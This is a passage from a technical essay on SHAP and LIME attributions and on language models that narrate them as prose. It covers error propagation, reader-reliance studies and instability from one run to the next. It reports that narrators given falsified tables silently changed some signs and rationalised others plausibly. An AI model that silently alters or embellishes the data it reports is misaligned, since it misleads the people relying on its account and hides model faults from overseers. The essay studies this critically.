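Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution alone. Suppose a loan applicant has a SHAP value for income and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would lower the risk score. The applicant needs some rule for turning the attribution into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers yes when yes is correct, and specificity is the probability that it answers no when no is correct. The theorem concerns the worst cases among the models that the lender might be using:

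sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case no rule based on the attribution is better than a coin.

Suppose risk depends only on income, the applicant's income is 40, and the baseline is 60. In one model, the risk falls steadily from 0.60 at an income of 40 to 0.40 at 60. In another, it rises from 0.60 at 40 to 0.65 at 45, then falls to 0.40 at 60. The SHAP value for income is the risk at 40 minus the risk at 60, which is +0.20 in both models. Raising the applicant's income to 45 lowers the risk in the first model and raises it in the second, so any rule that predicts the direction of this change from the +0.20 alone is wrong about one of them.

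The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet this condition, while Bilodeau and colleagues treat LIME separately.
- The baseline lies outside the range of inputs that the question is about. In the example, the question is about incomes from 40 to 45 and the baseline is 60.
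- The possible models are flexible enough to change direction between the input and the baseline. Neural networks easily are.

The result doesn't apply if the applicant knows that the model is linear, because its slope is then the same everywhere. It also doesn't rule out using gradients to predict the effect of tiny changes, or running the model with an income of 45 to see its output. Because the result concerns the worst case, SHAP values may still be a decent guide to a model that changes smoothly, but they don't show whether a given model changes smoothly.

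Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This summary is too broad. In the example, SHAP satisfies all its own requirements and correctly calculates the difference between an income of 40 and an income of 60, but the applicant wanted to know about an income of 45.

### Three kinds of fault

An attribution can let its reader down in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

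An attribution can be a noisy estimate of the exact number the method is meant to compute. Kernel SHAP, for example, works from a sample, so its output can differ from the exact Shapley values and change from one run to the next. A larger sample reduces the error.

An attribution can also be a correct answer to a different question from the reader's. A SHAP value measured against the average applicant helps explain why this person's score differs from the average. A reader may think it explains why the lender refused this person and approved someone else, but that requires a comparison with approved applicants. Recomputing the attribution with approved applicants as the baseline would fix this, whereas more samples would only make the original estimate more precise.

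Finally, the attribution can measure something irrelevant to the reader's purpose. For the model that needs both features, 0.5 and 0.5 is the exact and fair division of the output, but it doesn't show what happens when A is removed. A reader who wants to know that needs to run the model without A.

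## How the two layers combine, and when the result misleads

A loan applicant who reads a narration usually sees neither the attribution nor the model, and wants to know whether the prose is true of the model. The answer depends on both the attribution method and the narrator. In the simple loan formula, an income of 40 rather than 60 adds 0.20 to the risk. Suppose a sound attribution gives income +0.20 and a faulty one gives it −0.20. The narrator can report either of them rightly or wrongly:

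| Attribution | Narration | Example | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (+0.20) | Faithful | "The applicant's income raised the risk." | Yes |
| Faithful (+0.20) | Unfaithful | "The applicant's income lowered the risk." | No |
| Unfaithful (−0.20) | Faithful | "The applicant's income lowered the risk." | No |
| Unfaithful (−0.20) | Unfaithful | "The applicant's income raised the risk." | Yes, by luck |

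The applicant can't tell whether a false sentence comes from the narrator or the attribution method, because it reads the same either way. Checking the prose against the attribution catches only the narrator's mistakes. It also rejects a sentence that misreports a wrong attribution but happens to be true of the model.

A second mistake about the sign of a feature's contribution undoes the first because a sign has only two values, but two mistakes about the feature's rank or the size of its contribution usually leave a wrong answer.

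### How the errors add up

Suppose 250 narrations cover four features each, which makes 1,000 signs. Suppose also that the attribution method gets the model's sign wrong in 200 cases (20%), and the narrator misreports the attribution's sign in 20 (2%). The best current narrators have an error rate of about 2%. The 20% is only an illustration, because there is no general error rate for the attributions that narrators receive.

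A sign in the prose is wrong about the model if either the attribution or the narrator got it wrong, but not both. The total depends on where the narrator's 20 mistakes fall. If they all fall on signs that the attribution had right, 200 + 20 = 220 of the 1,000 signs are wrong, or 22%. If they all fall on signs that the attribution had wrong, they correct 20 of the 200, which leaves 180, or 18%. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, a fifth of the narrator's mistakes (four) correct a wrong sign and the other 16 add new errors, so 200 - 4 + 16 = 212 signs are wrong, or 21.2%.

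In general, if a is the attribution's error rate, n is the narrator's and b is the share of signs that both get wrong,

share of signs wrong about the model = a + n − 2b

Replacing this narrator with a perfect one would lower the independent figure from 21.2% to 20%, while halving the attribution's errors would lower it to 11.6%. Improving the narrator helps more when it is poor. GPT-4o mini got 28.8% of signs wrong in the 2026 tests described earlier, and combined with the same attribution it would be wrong about the model on 37.3% of signs. Once a narrator's error rate is down to a few percent, improving it further makes little difference.

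The gap is wider for whole narrations. If all errors are independent, 92% of the four-feature narrations would pass when their signs are checked against the attribution, but only 39% would have all four signs correct for the model. With a perfect narrator, every narration would pass the check, and 41% would have all four signs correct for the model.

Some systems nevertheless apply their main safeguard to the narrator. *EvalxNLP* (2025) describes a tool for comparing attribution methods on language-processing models. To prevent unfaithful explanations, its developers have the language model describe attribution scores but not give its own explanation of a decision. That should lower n, but it doesn't change a. The tool also has the language model describe evaluation scores for the attribution methods, which gives users some information about the attribution layer.

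The formula implies that a more faithful narrator can make the result less accurate. If all the narrator's mistakes correct false signs, replacing it with a perfect narrator raises the share of wrong signs from 18% to 20%. This would happen if false signs tended to look odd and the narrator tended to "fix" odd signs, and there is some evidence that narrators do fix them.

### What narrators do with a false table

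Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately gave narrators false attributions. They took 60 cases, 20 each from datasets about football awards, credit risk and pupils' results, and used SHAP to explain a random forest's prediction in each case. They then reversed the order of the features in the table of the four largest SHAP values, so that the most important feature received the smallest value and the least important received the largest. They also gave each feature the opposite of its original sign.

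Each feature kept its real value, average and description, and the rest of the prompt was unchanged, so the prompt gave no warning that the table was false. A false table could imply, for instance, that scoring five goals made a team less likely to have the man of the match.

The researchers then scored the signs in each narration against the original table. A narrator that copied the false table perfectly would score 0%, and each sign it changed back to the original would count as correct. They ran the whole procedure four times, so the results below are ranges. The last column shows how the perplexity of the narrators' reasons changed compared with reasons written from true tables. Perplexity was between 74 and 103 for the true tables, and a rise would mean the reasons had become less plausible.

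| Narrator | Sign accuracy with true tables | False signs restored | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3–98.7% | 28.8–31.2% | −7 to +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.2% | 30.8–31.2% | −18 to −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.3–98.8% | 23.7–26.7% | −1 to +14 |
| Mistral Large | 98.3–99.6% | 15.0–17.5% | −16 to −4 |

The narrators kept most of the false signs but changed 15% to 31% of them back to the true sign. Carelessness alone would explain about 4% at most, which is how often the narrators got signs wrong when the tables were true. They almost never restored the true ranking, with a rank accuracy of 1% to 6%, and they copied about 98% of the feature values correctly.

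The reasons did not become reliably less plausible. Perplexity fell for Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and its change for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from a small fall to a larger rise. Perplexity is a crude measure of plausibility, but it had risen in nearly every case when the researchers spoiled sensible reasons by hand. The researchers suggest that the narrators tried to make whatever the table contained sound plausible, rather than simply negating a sensible reason.

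A plausible reason is therefore poor evidence that the attribution behind it is right. If a faulty attribution assigned −0.20 to our applicant's income, a language model could write that people on modest incomes tend to borrow cautiously. That sentence would sound as sensible as the one about having less room for repayments, and the applicant would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

The restored signs are harder to judge. In the data on pupils, narrators most often restored the sign for the number of classes a pupil had failed before. The false tables counted past failures in the pupil's favour, and the narrators described them as a weakness. They also restored the sign for how often a pupil goes out. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues connect this with a known tendency of language models to rely on what they learned in training when a prompt contradicts it. They caution that a feature's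 SHAP sign depends heavily on whether its value is above or below average, so the direction of each correction was largely fixed in advance. The stronger evidence is that narrators corrected the least believable feature most often.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found something similar in language models that classified financial records. The models' accounts of whether a feature had pushed their decision up or down often contradicted the SHAP values. Gemma 2 9B agreed with SHAP 50.0% of the time on average, and 57.2% when it also had to give its reasons. The paper concludes that the models' answers partly reflect associations with the features' names. This is only indirect support, because the models were explaining their own decisions rather than narrating a table.

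Restoring a sign was helpful in this experiment because the tables were false. But the narrators had no access to the random forest, so they could not check the tables against it. The same table might correctly describe a model that had learned something strange. Suppose a school gives intensive tutoring to anyone who fails a class, and a model trained on its records learns that past failures predict a pass. A narrator that reversed the sign would hide this pattern from the school's staff, who would need to know about it before using the model on pupils elsewhere.

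Something like this already happens with real attributions, as when GPT-4o mini misreported every "critical" credit history in the German loan data.

All four narrators in the inverted-table experiment date from 2024. Newer ones probably stay closer to the table, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 usually reported such counterintuitive signs correctly. That makes them better at reporting a model's real oddities, but it should also make them more likely to repeat an attribution's mistakes.

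### How a faithful narration can mislead

A narration can mislead, then, even if the narrator does its job perfectly. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The prose matches the attribution.
2. The attribution is wrong about the model.
3. Readers take the prose to be about the model.
4. Nothing in the prose reveals the fault.

If all four hold, readers come away with a false belief about the model.

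Good narrators now match the attribution on nearly every feature. Attributions are sometimes wrong, whether because the method is unstable, because another method would have given a different answer, or because the baseline doesn't suit the reader's question. The argument holds even if these mistakes are rare, because a faithful narrator passes on any that occur.

The claims about readers are less certain. The wording of narrations encourages people to read them as descriptions of the model. For example, "The main reason for the high risk score is the applicant's income" mentions a score and an income, but not SHAP or a baseline. Readers might still discount such sentences or notice when something is off, and only experiments can show whether they do.

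### How far readers rely on explanations

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant judged ten applicants from 11 features, then saw a model's advice and could change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time.

The study had five groups of about 60 people each. A control group saw only the advice. The second group could also open a dashboard with SHAP charts and four other kinds of explanation. Two more groups accessed the same explanations through chatbots with fixed menus, and one of these chatbots also steered people towards the features they had used themselves. The last group typed questions to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose an explanation and put it into prose.

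The most revealing cases are those where the participant was right at first and the model was wrong. This is how often, on average, people then kept their own correct answer:

| What people saw with the advice | Kept their correct answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| Dashboard | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 23% |
| Menu chatbot with steering | 26% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 11% |

All the groups with explanations did significantly worse than the control group. The GPT-4 group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group, but did not differ significantly from the menu chatbot groups. Overall accuracy ranged only from 62% to 67%, partly because people with explanations also accepted more of the model's good advice.

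He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the other four, so its result is more exploratory. That group spent the most time on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group, so haste is unlikely to explain its result.

The GPT-4 group also did worst on what He and colleagues call objective feature understanding. They asked people for the three features that had most influenced their decision and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. This is a doubtful measure of understanding, since someone may understand the ranking and still base their decision on other features. It also treats the SHAP ranking as the truth about the model, so a person whose understanding of the model was more accurate than the ranking would score lower.

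In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with pictures of dogs. Participants identified breeds with help from a model. They saw either a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced the model's answer or the same heat map with a narrative by GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident and more likely to accept the model's wrong answers, but no more accurate.

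In both studies, the model's predictions were wrong, and nobody had tampered with the explanations. An attribution can accurately describe a model that makes a bad decision. The results show that people treat an explanation as a reason to accept the model's conclusion, but they don't show how readily people believe a false statement about how the model works. Treating an explanation this way would make little sense if people didn't think it was about the model.

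### Whether readers can notice a fault

*From XAI to Stories*, a factorial study by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (January 2026), suggests that readers can't rely on clumsy prose as a sign of faulty attributions. Three language models explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They always received the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's typical error, along with SHAP values, LIME values or no attribution.

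Two language models then scored 660 explanations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to laypeople, relevance to experts and helpfulness. For the three machine-learning forecasters, these were the averages:

| Attribution in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to experts | Average of all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 3.97 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 3.94 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 3.78 | 4.24 |

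Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant, and it was small. The choice of narrator made a much larger difference, with averages ranging from 3.90 for Llama 3 8B to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1.

The judges checked only whether an explanation matched the information in its prompt. An explanation written without an attribution could therefore score 4.49 for accuracy, because its prompt contained no attribution for it to contradict.

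Good writing is therefore almost no evidence of a good attribution, or of any attribution at all. The study is a limited test of this because it used only three weeks from one household and included no attribution that the researchers knew to be false. If SHAP and LIME agreed about those weeks, their equal scores are unsurprising. The result for narrators with no attribution doesn't depend on whether SHAP and LIME agreed.

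A follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026), tested whether such prose improves decisions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers and made 2,730 judgments about forecasts for 60 weeks. Narrations did not significantly improve accuracy on four kinds of task. In one, the models had to predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay similar after changes to the three most influential inputs. They were right 57.9% of the time with a narration and 53.3% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

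In another task, the judges estimated how far off a forecast was. All of them saw the SHAP values. Some also saw the narration for that week, and some saw a placebo, which was a narration written for a different week:

| Narration | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The placebo described the wrong numbers, while the right ones were available for comparison. It still raised confidence almost as much as the real narration, although its effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

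The last task bears most directly on the argument about faithful narrations. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the household's recent consumption figures, lowering them in cold weeks and raising them in warm ones. They then reran the forecasting model and SHAP on the false figures and had the narrators describe the results. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narration and 15% with one.

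The judges with narrations also approved more of the sound forecasts, 98.3% against 95.0% for the judges without them. The narrations may have made them more willing to call any forecast reliable, rather than worse at telling good forecasts from bad.

The inputs were wrong in this task, and SHAP correctly described how the model responded to them. The narrations still had the effect that the argument predicts for a false attribution. They described the numbers faithfully and were more reassuring than the numbers alone. Any narrator could have pointed out that a household rarely uses so little electricity in winter, but Lukassen and colleagues found that the narrations made the misleading attributions seem sensible.

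The study's main weakness is that it used language models rather than people. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be affected even more, because fluent writing tends to impress them, but they have not tested this.

### Whether a chart would be any better

A SHAP chart of a faulty attribution is just as false as a paragraph about it, and carries no warning either. A reader might therefore reasonably object that the argument is a criticism of attributions and has nothing to do with prose.

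People read too much into charts. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this in September in *Explanation Navigator*, using a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people. One saw three negative contributions on a SHAP chart and concluded that those features' values were too low and had to go up, but a SHAP value alone can't show whether a feature's value is too low.

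They then tested 316 people online, half with SHAP charts and half with curves that show how the score changes as one feature varies. Four of the ten test questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

One group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it meant. The other two had also practised with a chatbot, which was no longer available during the test. In its simpler version, the chatbot told people when the explanation could not answer their question and why. In its full version, it also gave them a different explanation that could. These are the results for the SHAP charts:

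| Preparation | Right on answerable questions | Recognised unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also gives another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

With only a chart and a note, people recognised fewer than a third of the questions that the chart could not answer. With the curves, they recognised only 16.4%. This supports the premise that readers take an attribution to be about the model, because they used it to answer questions about the model that it does not settle.

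The dashboard in the study by He and colleagues also had no narrator, and it halved the rate at which people stuck to a correct answer. So the objection is right that charts can hide faults and encourage too much trust.

Prose still seems to lead to worse judgments. The GPT-4 assistant led people to abandon more correct answers than the dashboard did. When Naiseh and colleagues added a narrative to the same heat map, people accepted more wrong predictions. In the corrupted-inputs task, the judges always saw the SHAP values, and they did worse when they also had a narration. Each comparison has its own weakness, but all three had similar results.

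Prose can also give a reason for a false sign in an attribution, as the narrators of the inverted tables did, or change a sign that looks wrong without telling the reader. A chart can do neither, so a reader who sees on a chart that past failures improve a pupil's chances may notice that something is odd.

On the other hand, an explanation in words can state its own limits, and Xuan and colleagues show that people can learn from this. A caption could state a chart's limits too. However, people who used the chatbot that only explained limits rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, even though they understood it better.

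### The missing experiment

A direct test of the argument would vary how faithful the attribution is while keeping the narration equally faithful to it. No published study appears to do this. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues varied the attribution, but they did not test the narrations on readers, and the narrations did not stay faithful to the false attribution tables.

The closest thing to a direct test uses pictures instead of prose. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one stretch of the curve contained an added peak or valley, which was hard to pick out among the other bumps. A heat map highlighted that stretch.

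For some groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. The heat maps otherwise looked alike. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without it:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
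| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so with an overlap of 70% or less, people had learned almost nothing about how the AI worked. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret. Even with perfect heat maps, most people could not name the right pattern.

Participants were also poor at judging how much the explanations had helped them. Their ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only in the group with fully correct heat maps. This is the best human evidence that a fault in an attribution can go unnoticed, and these participants had feedback during practice, which a loan applicant never gets.

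The study tested only where explanations pointed. The explanations had no signs that could be wrong and gave no reasons that could make a mistake sound sensible. Baer and colleagues also review three earlier experiments with deliberately wrong explanations. In one, wrong written explanations made people worse at identifying architectural styles, both with the AI's help and later on their own. Those explanations did not come from an attribution, and the experiment measured people's task performance rather than their beliefs about the model.

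A direct test could combine two existing methods. Baer and colleagues show how to control the size of the fault, and *Fool Me Once?* (2024) shows how to compare explanation formats. Its 85 clinical participants received an AI system's advice on medical images with no explanation, with a heat map, with text and with both, in random order.

In a combined experiment, researchers could take a model whose formula they know and reverse a chosen share of the signs in its attributions. A template would turn each attribution into prose, so that every narration matched its attribution exactly. Some readers would get the prose and others a chart, and all would predict what the model does when an input changes. If readers of the prose made more mistakes than readers of the chart as the share of false signs grew, and were just as confident, the prose would be part of the problem. If the two groups did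 equally badly, the objection about charts would be right.

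## Instability from one run to the next

A loan applicant who doubts an explanation could ask the lender to run the attribution method again. The applicant's details and the underlying model haven't changed, so the numbers should be the same. With SHAP and LIME they often aren't, because both methods usually estimate their answer from random samples. If two runs aim at the same target quantity and return different numbers, at most one of them is exactly right. (A feature can also raise one applicant's risk and lower another's, but that isn't instability, because the inputs differ.)

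### Where the randomness comes from

Kernel SHAP can draw random samples at two points. The background rows are often a random sample of the training data. Kernel SHAP also tries only a sample of the possible combinations of features to treat as present, because a model with 16 features has 65,536 of them.

LIME's randomness comes from the altered copies of the input, and studies use different numbers of them. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge explanations, uses 1,000 per explanation, while Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses 5,000.

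Patel reran SHAP and LIME on a random forest that uses 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For 120 people, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution changed about five times as much with LIME as with SHAP. The three most important features usually stayed the same with either method.

Some attributions don't vary between runs. TreeSHAP is exact, so it returns the same values whenever the model and background rows are the same. The OCBC system for finding money mules uses TreeSHAP, so its attributions don't vary from sampling feature combinations. Kernel SHAP is also exact when it evaluates every feature combination, which the R package kernelshap does for models with up to eight features.

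When TreeSHAP uses background rows, its values are exact only for those rows. SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random rows, and a new draw changes the values. TreeSHAP can also run without background rows by using the number of training examples that went down each branch, which avoids the random draw.

Users of the SHAP library may never notice the variation. SHAP's sampling function picks 100 rows by default and always uses the same random seed, so a rerun on the same data picks the same rows.

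### How a sign can flip

In the simple loan formula, each extra thousand of income lowers the risk by 0.01. Suppose an applicant has an income of 56 thousand, in a population with a mean income of 60 thousand and a standard deviation of 20 thousand. Measured against the whole population, the attribution to income is 0.01 × (60 − 56) = +0.04. The applicant earns slightly less than average, so income slightly raises the risk.

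Now suppose the lender uses a random sample of background rows instead of the whole population. The attribution becomes

0.01 × (mean income in the sample − 56)

and its sign flips whenever the sample's mean income is below 56. The mean of 25 random rows has a standard error of 20 / √25 = 4, so the attribution has a standard error of 0.04. A flip needs a sample mean at least one standard error too low, which happens in about 16% of runs:

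| Background rows | Standard error of the attribution | Runs with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | Almost none |

In most runs, a faithful narrator would write something like this:

> The applicant's income of 56,000 slightly raised the risk score, since a modest income leaves less room for repayments.

In the others, it would write:

> The applicant's income of 56,000 slightly lowered the risk score, since a regular income of this size leaves room for repayments.

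Both sentences would score 100% for sign accuracy, because each matches its own attribution. Neither mentions that another run could have produced the other.

Large attributions are much less likely to change sign from one run to the next. An applicant with an income of 40 has an attribution of +0.20, which is ten standard errors from zero with 100 rows. Narrators usually receive only the largest attributions, so readers never see many of the signs most likely to flip. But an applicant who is close to average in every respect has no large attributions, so the narrator will describe the largest of the small ones.

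The order of the features changes more easily than the signs of their attributions. Suppose the loan contributes +0.03 in every run. With 100 background rows, income's attribution still has the right sign 98% of the time, but it is smaller than the loan's in about 31% of runs, and the narration would then name the loan as the main reason.

### How often the main reasons change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens with real data. They use the term explanation multiplicity for cases where the same procedure produces several different explanations of one prediction. Their four datasets were German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people in Virginia) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). They trained five models on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (another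 ensemble of trees) and two neural networks.

To measure instability, they kept the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times for each person in the test data, drawing 100 background rows each time. They then compared the attributions in each of the ten possible pairs of runs. Kernel SHAP tried up to 1,024 combinations of features, which covers every combination for a model with ten features or fewer. On every dataset except German Credit, differences between runs should therefore come almost entirely from the background rows.

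They also retrained each model with different seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. An attribution that changes after retraining may be correct both times, since the new model can behave differently from the old one. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the attributions more than new background rows did, but the background rows had the larger effect on the two large datasets. A lender with plenty of data therefore can't assume that a well-trained model will have stable explanations.

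How unstable SHAP looks depends heavily on the measure. Hwang and colleagues first measured the distance between two attributions as the square root of the summed squared changes. They compared it with the distance expected from dividing a typical total among the features partly at random. The share of pairs above that reference level rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

They then checked whether both runs had the same three features at the top. These are the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the highest rates of change in the top three when the background rows were random:

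| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature | People whose leading feature changed within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, two runs for the same borrower named different leading features more than 40% of the time. The distance measure doesn't capture this because a tiny change can reorder features with similar attributions. In the loan example, a drop in income's attribution from +0.04 to +0.02 adds little distance but changes the main reason for the score.

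The model gave one loan applicant in the German data a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and no two of the five SHAP runs had the same top three features for that applicant. In one run, they were loan amount, number of existing credits and loan length. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The number of existing credits ranked as high as second and as low as eleventh. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

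The 94% also shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Across the datasets, explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions (probabilities of 0.4 to 0.6) than for confident ones (at most 0.1 or at least 0.9). On Give Me Some Credit, however, the order of the features varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones with several of the models. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions there are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them, but they didn't test this directly.

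Using more background rows reduces the instability but doesn't always eliminate it. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using the whole training set reduced the share to zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks still differed with the whole training set, because Kernel SHAP was still sampling from the 65,536 combinations of features.

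Choosing the rows more cleverly made less difference. A technique that picks 100 representative rows reduced how often the leading feature changed between runs on Give Me Some Credit, from 42.9% to 32.0%, but slightly increased it on German Credit and Diabetes. Summarising the background by clustering made runs agree much better, but it also changed the quantity being estimated.

Instability may be worse in models with many features. In a separate test on heart rhythm data with 278 features, the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs and the top three differed in 78% to 84%.

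The study measured the size and order of attributions but not how often their signs flipped, so there are no real-data figures yet to compare with the 2% and 16% in the loan example. Its main results table also describes the worst model. Still, a change in the leading feature is enough to alter the first sentence of most narrations.

Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how the results vary. This needn't take long for a single decision. One run for all 9,000 test borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower, so five runs for one refused applicant would take less than a minute.

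### Stable by which measure

*NEURON* reports results that seem more reassuring. It explains predictions of whether patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. Across 30 reruns of SHAP, the average cosine similarity to a fixed reference attribution was 0.96, where 1 means that two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 means that they are unrelated. The narration, also regenerated 30 times, kept naming essentially the same clinical factors.

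A few large numbers dominate cosine similarity, as they do distance. Suppose an applicant's existing debts contribute +0.30 to the risk, income +0.04 and the loan +0.03. If a rerun changes only income's contribution, to −0.04, the cosine similarity between the two attributions is 0.97. A score of 0.96 is therefore possible even when a feature's sign has reversed. *NEURON* acknowledges that a few large features may explain its high scores. When slight noise was added to the patient's data, the average overlap between the sets of top features was only 0.75 out of 1.

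The stability of the narrations is even weaker evidence about SHAP. All 30 came from the same fixed attribution, so they could not reflect any change in it. The measure also records only whether a narration mentions each factor, so two narrations would count as identical even if one said that low urine output raised the risk and the other said that it lowered it. And the developers used ordinary code to write out the list of important factors for the prompt, so it is unsurprising that the narrator kept mentioning them.

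The narrations' high coverage of the SHAP attribution is somewhat reassuring, because the developers measured it against a freshly computed attribution rather than the one behind the narration. The factors that mattered in the reference run mostly mattered in the reruns too. On a stricter test, which required the right name, value and direction for each factor, the narrations averaged 71.8%. Some of the shortfall could come from factors changing direction between SHAP runs and some from the narrator leaving things out, but the score doesn't separate the two.

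*NEURON* is decent evidence that SHAP can find the same dominant factors from run to run, but weak evidence that a reader would get the same account of how each one affected the prediction. The developers plan to study how instability in SHAP carries over into the narration.

### Why a repeatable story can still be wrong

Language models also add randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one. At zero, it always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same narration, apart from small computational differences.

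Setting the temperature to zero removes only the narrator's randomness. If the lender reruns SHAP for the applicant with an income of 56, the prompt changes, and even at temperature zero the narrator will write after some runs that income raised the risk and after others that income lowered it. If the lender keeps the first attribution and regenerates only the prose, the story will stay the same, but the repeats don't confirm the attribution because they all depend on the same random draw.

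The lender could also fix the seed that selects the background rows. The whole procedure would then be repeatable, but a bad draw would become permanent. Suppose the 100 chosen rows have a mean income of 58 instead of the population's 60. Every applicant with an income between 58 and 60 would get an income attribution with the wrong sign, and rerunning the procedure would never reveal the error.

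*XAI-Arena* fixes seeds where it can so that other researchers can trace each explanation, and a lender may need a fixed seed to reproduce a notice it sent a year ago. But an evaluation that uses only one seed can't measure how much the explanations would vary with another. Patel points out that a method would be perfectly stable if it returned the same list of numbers for every input.

### Intervals around an attribution

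A better response to randomness is to estimate how large it is. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that give each feature a range as well as a number.

Like the originals, the Bayesian versions fit a regression to the underlying model's outputs on altered inputs, but treat its coefficients as uncertain. They start with a broad probability distribution for each coefficient and narrow it as the outputs come in. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the final distribution. If the interval for income runs from −0.04 to +0.12, the sample is too small to tell whether income raised or lowered the risk.

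The intervals also help users decide how much computation is enough. Their width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of altered inputs, so halving the width takes about four times as many inputs. Slack and colleagues use this to estimate how many more inputs a user needs for a given precision. They also choose new inputs where the regression is least certain, instead of purely at random. *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning* takes a similar approach, choosing the inputs that reveal the most about the regression's coefficients.

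Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by treating the attribution from 10,000 altered inputs as the truth and checking how often the intervals from smaller samples contained it. A good result means that the interval predicts what LIME or SHAP would return with much more computation, but not that this answer describes the underlying model well.

With enough altered inputs, the intervals shrink toward zero even if a straight line describes the model poorly. In Patel's experiment, LIME's regression typically accounted for only about 55% of the local variation in the model's output. More sampling would have given precise coefficients for the same poor fit. BayesLIME separately estimates the regression's remaining error, which doesn't disappear with more sampling, so a user who looks at both the intervals and this error has some warning.

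The interval can omit other sources of variation. If BayesSHAP uses one fixed set of background rows, its intervals don't include the variation that Hwang and colleagues found when they drew new rows. In the loan example, the formula is linear and has only four combinations of features, so the interval for a fixed set of rows could be extremely narrow around an attribution with the wrong sign. Separate intervals for each feature also don't directly give the probability that two features will swap ranks, and Hwang and colleagues note that the evaluation by Slack and colleagues didn't cover changes in rank.

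The intervals also treat the trained model as fixed. *But Are You Sure?* proposes wider-ranging intervals for people who use explanations to learn about the world. In its example, the outcome depends on one feature, but models fitted to 100 subsamples of the data consistently underestimate that feature's importance. This error matters to a doctor studying what causes a disease. It matters less to a refused loan applicant who wants to know what the lender's model did, because that model made the decision, even if another sample of data would have produced a different model.

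An interval from one method also does not account for what a different method would have returned. SHAP and LIME can each produce a narrow interval for income's attribution, and the two intervals may not overlap.

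## Disagreement between SHAP and LIME

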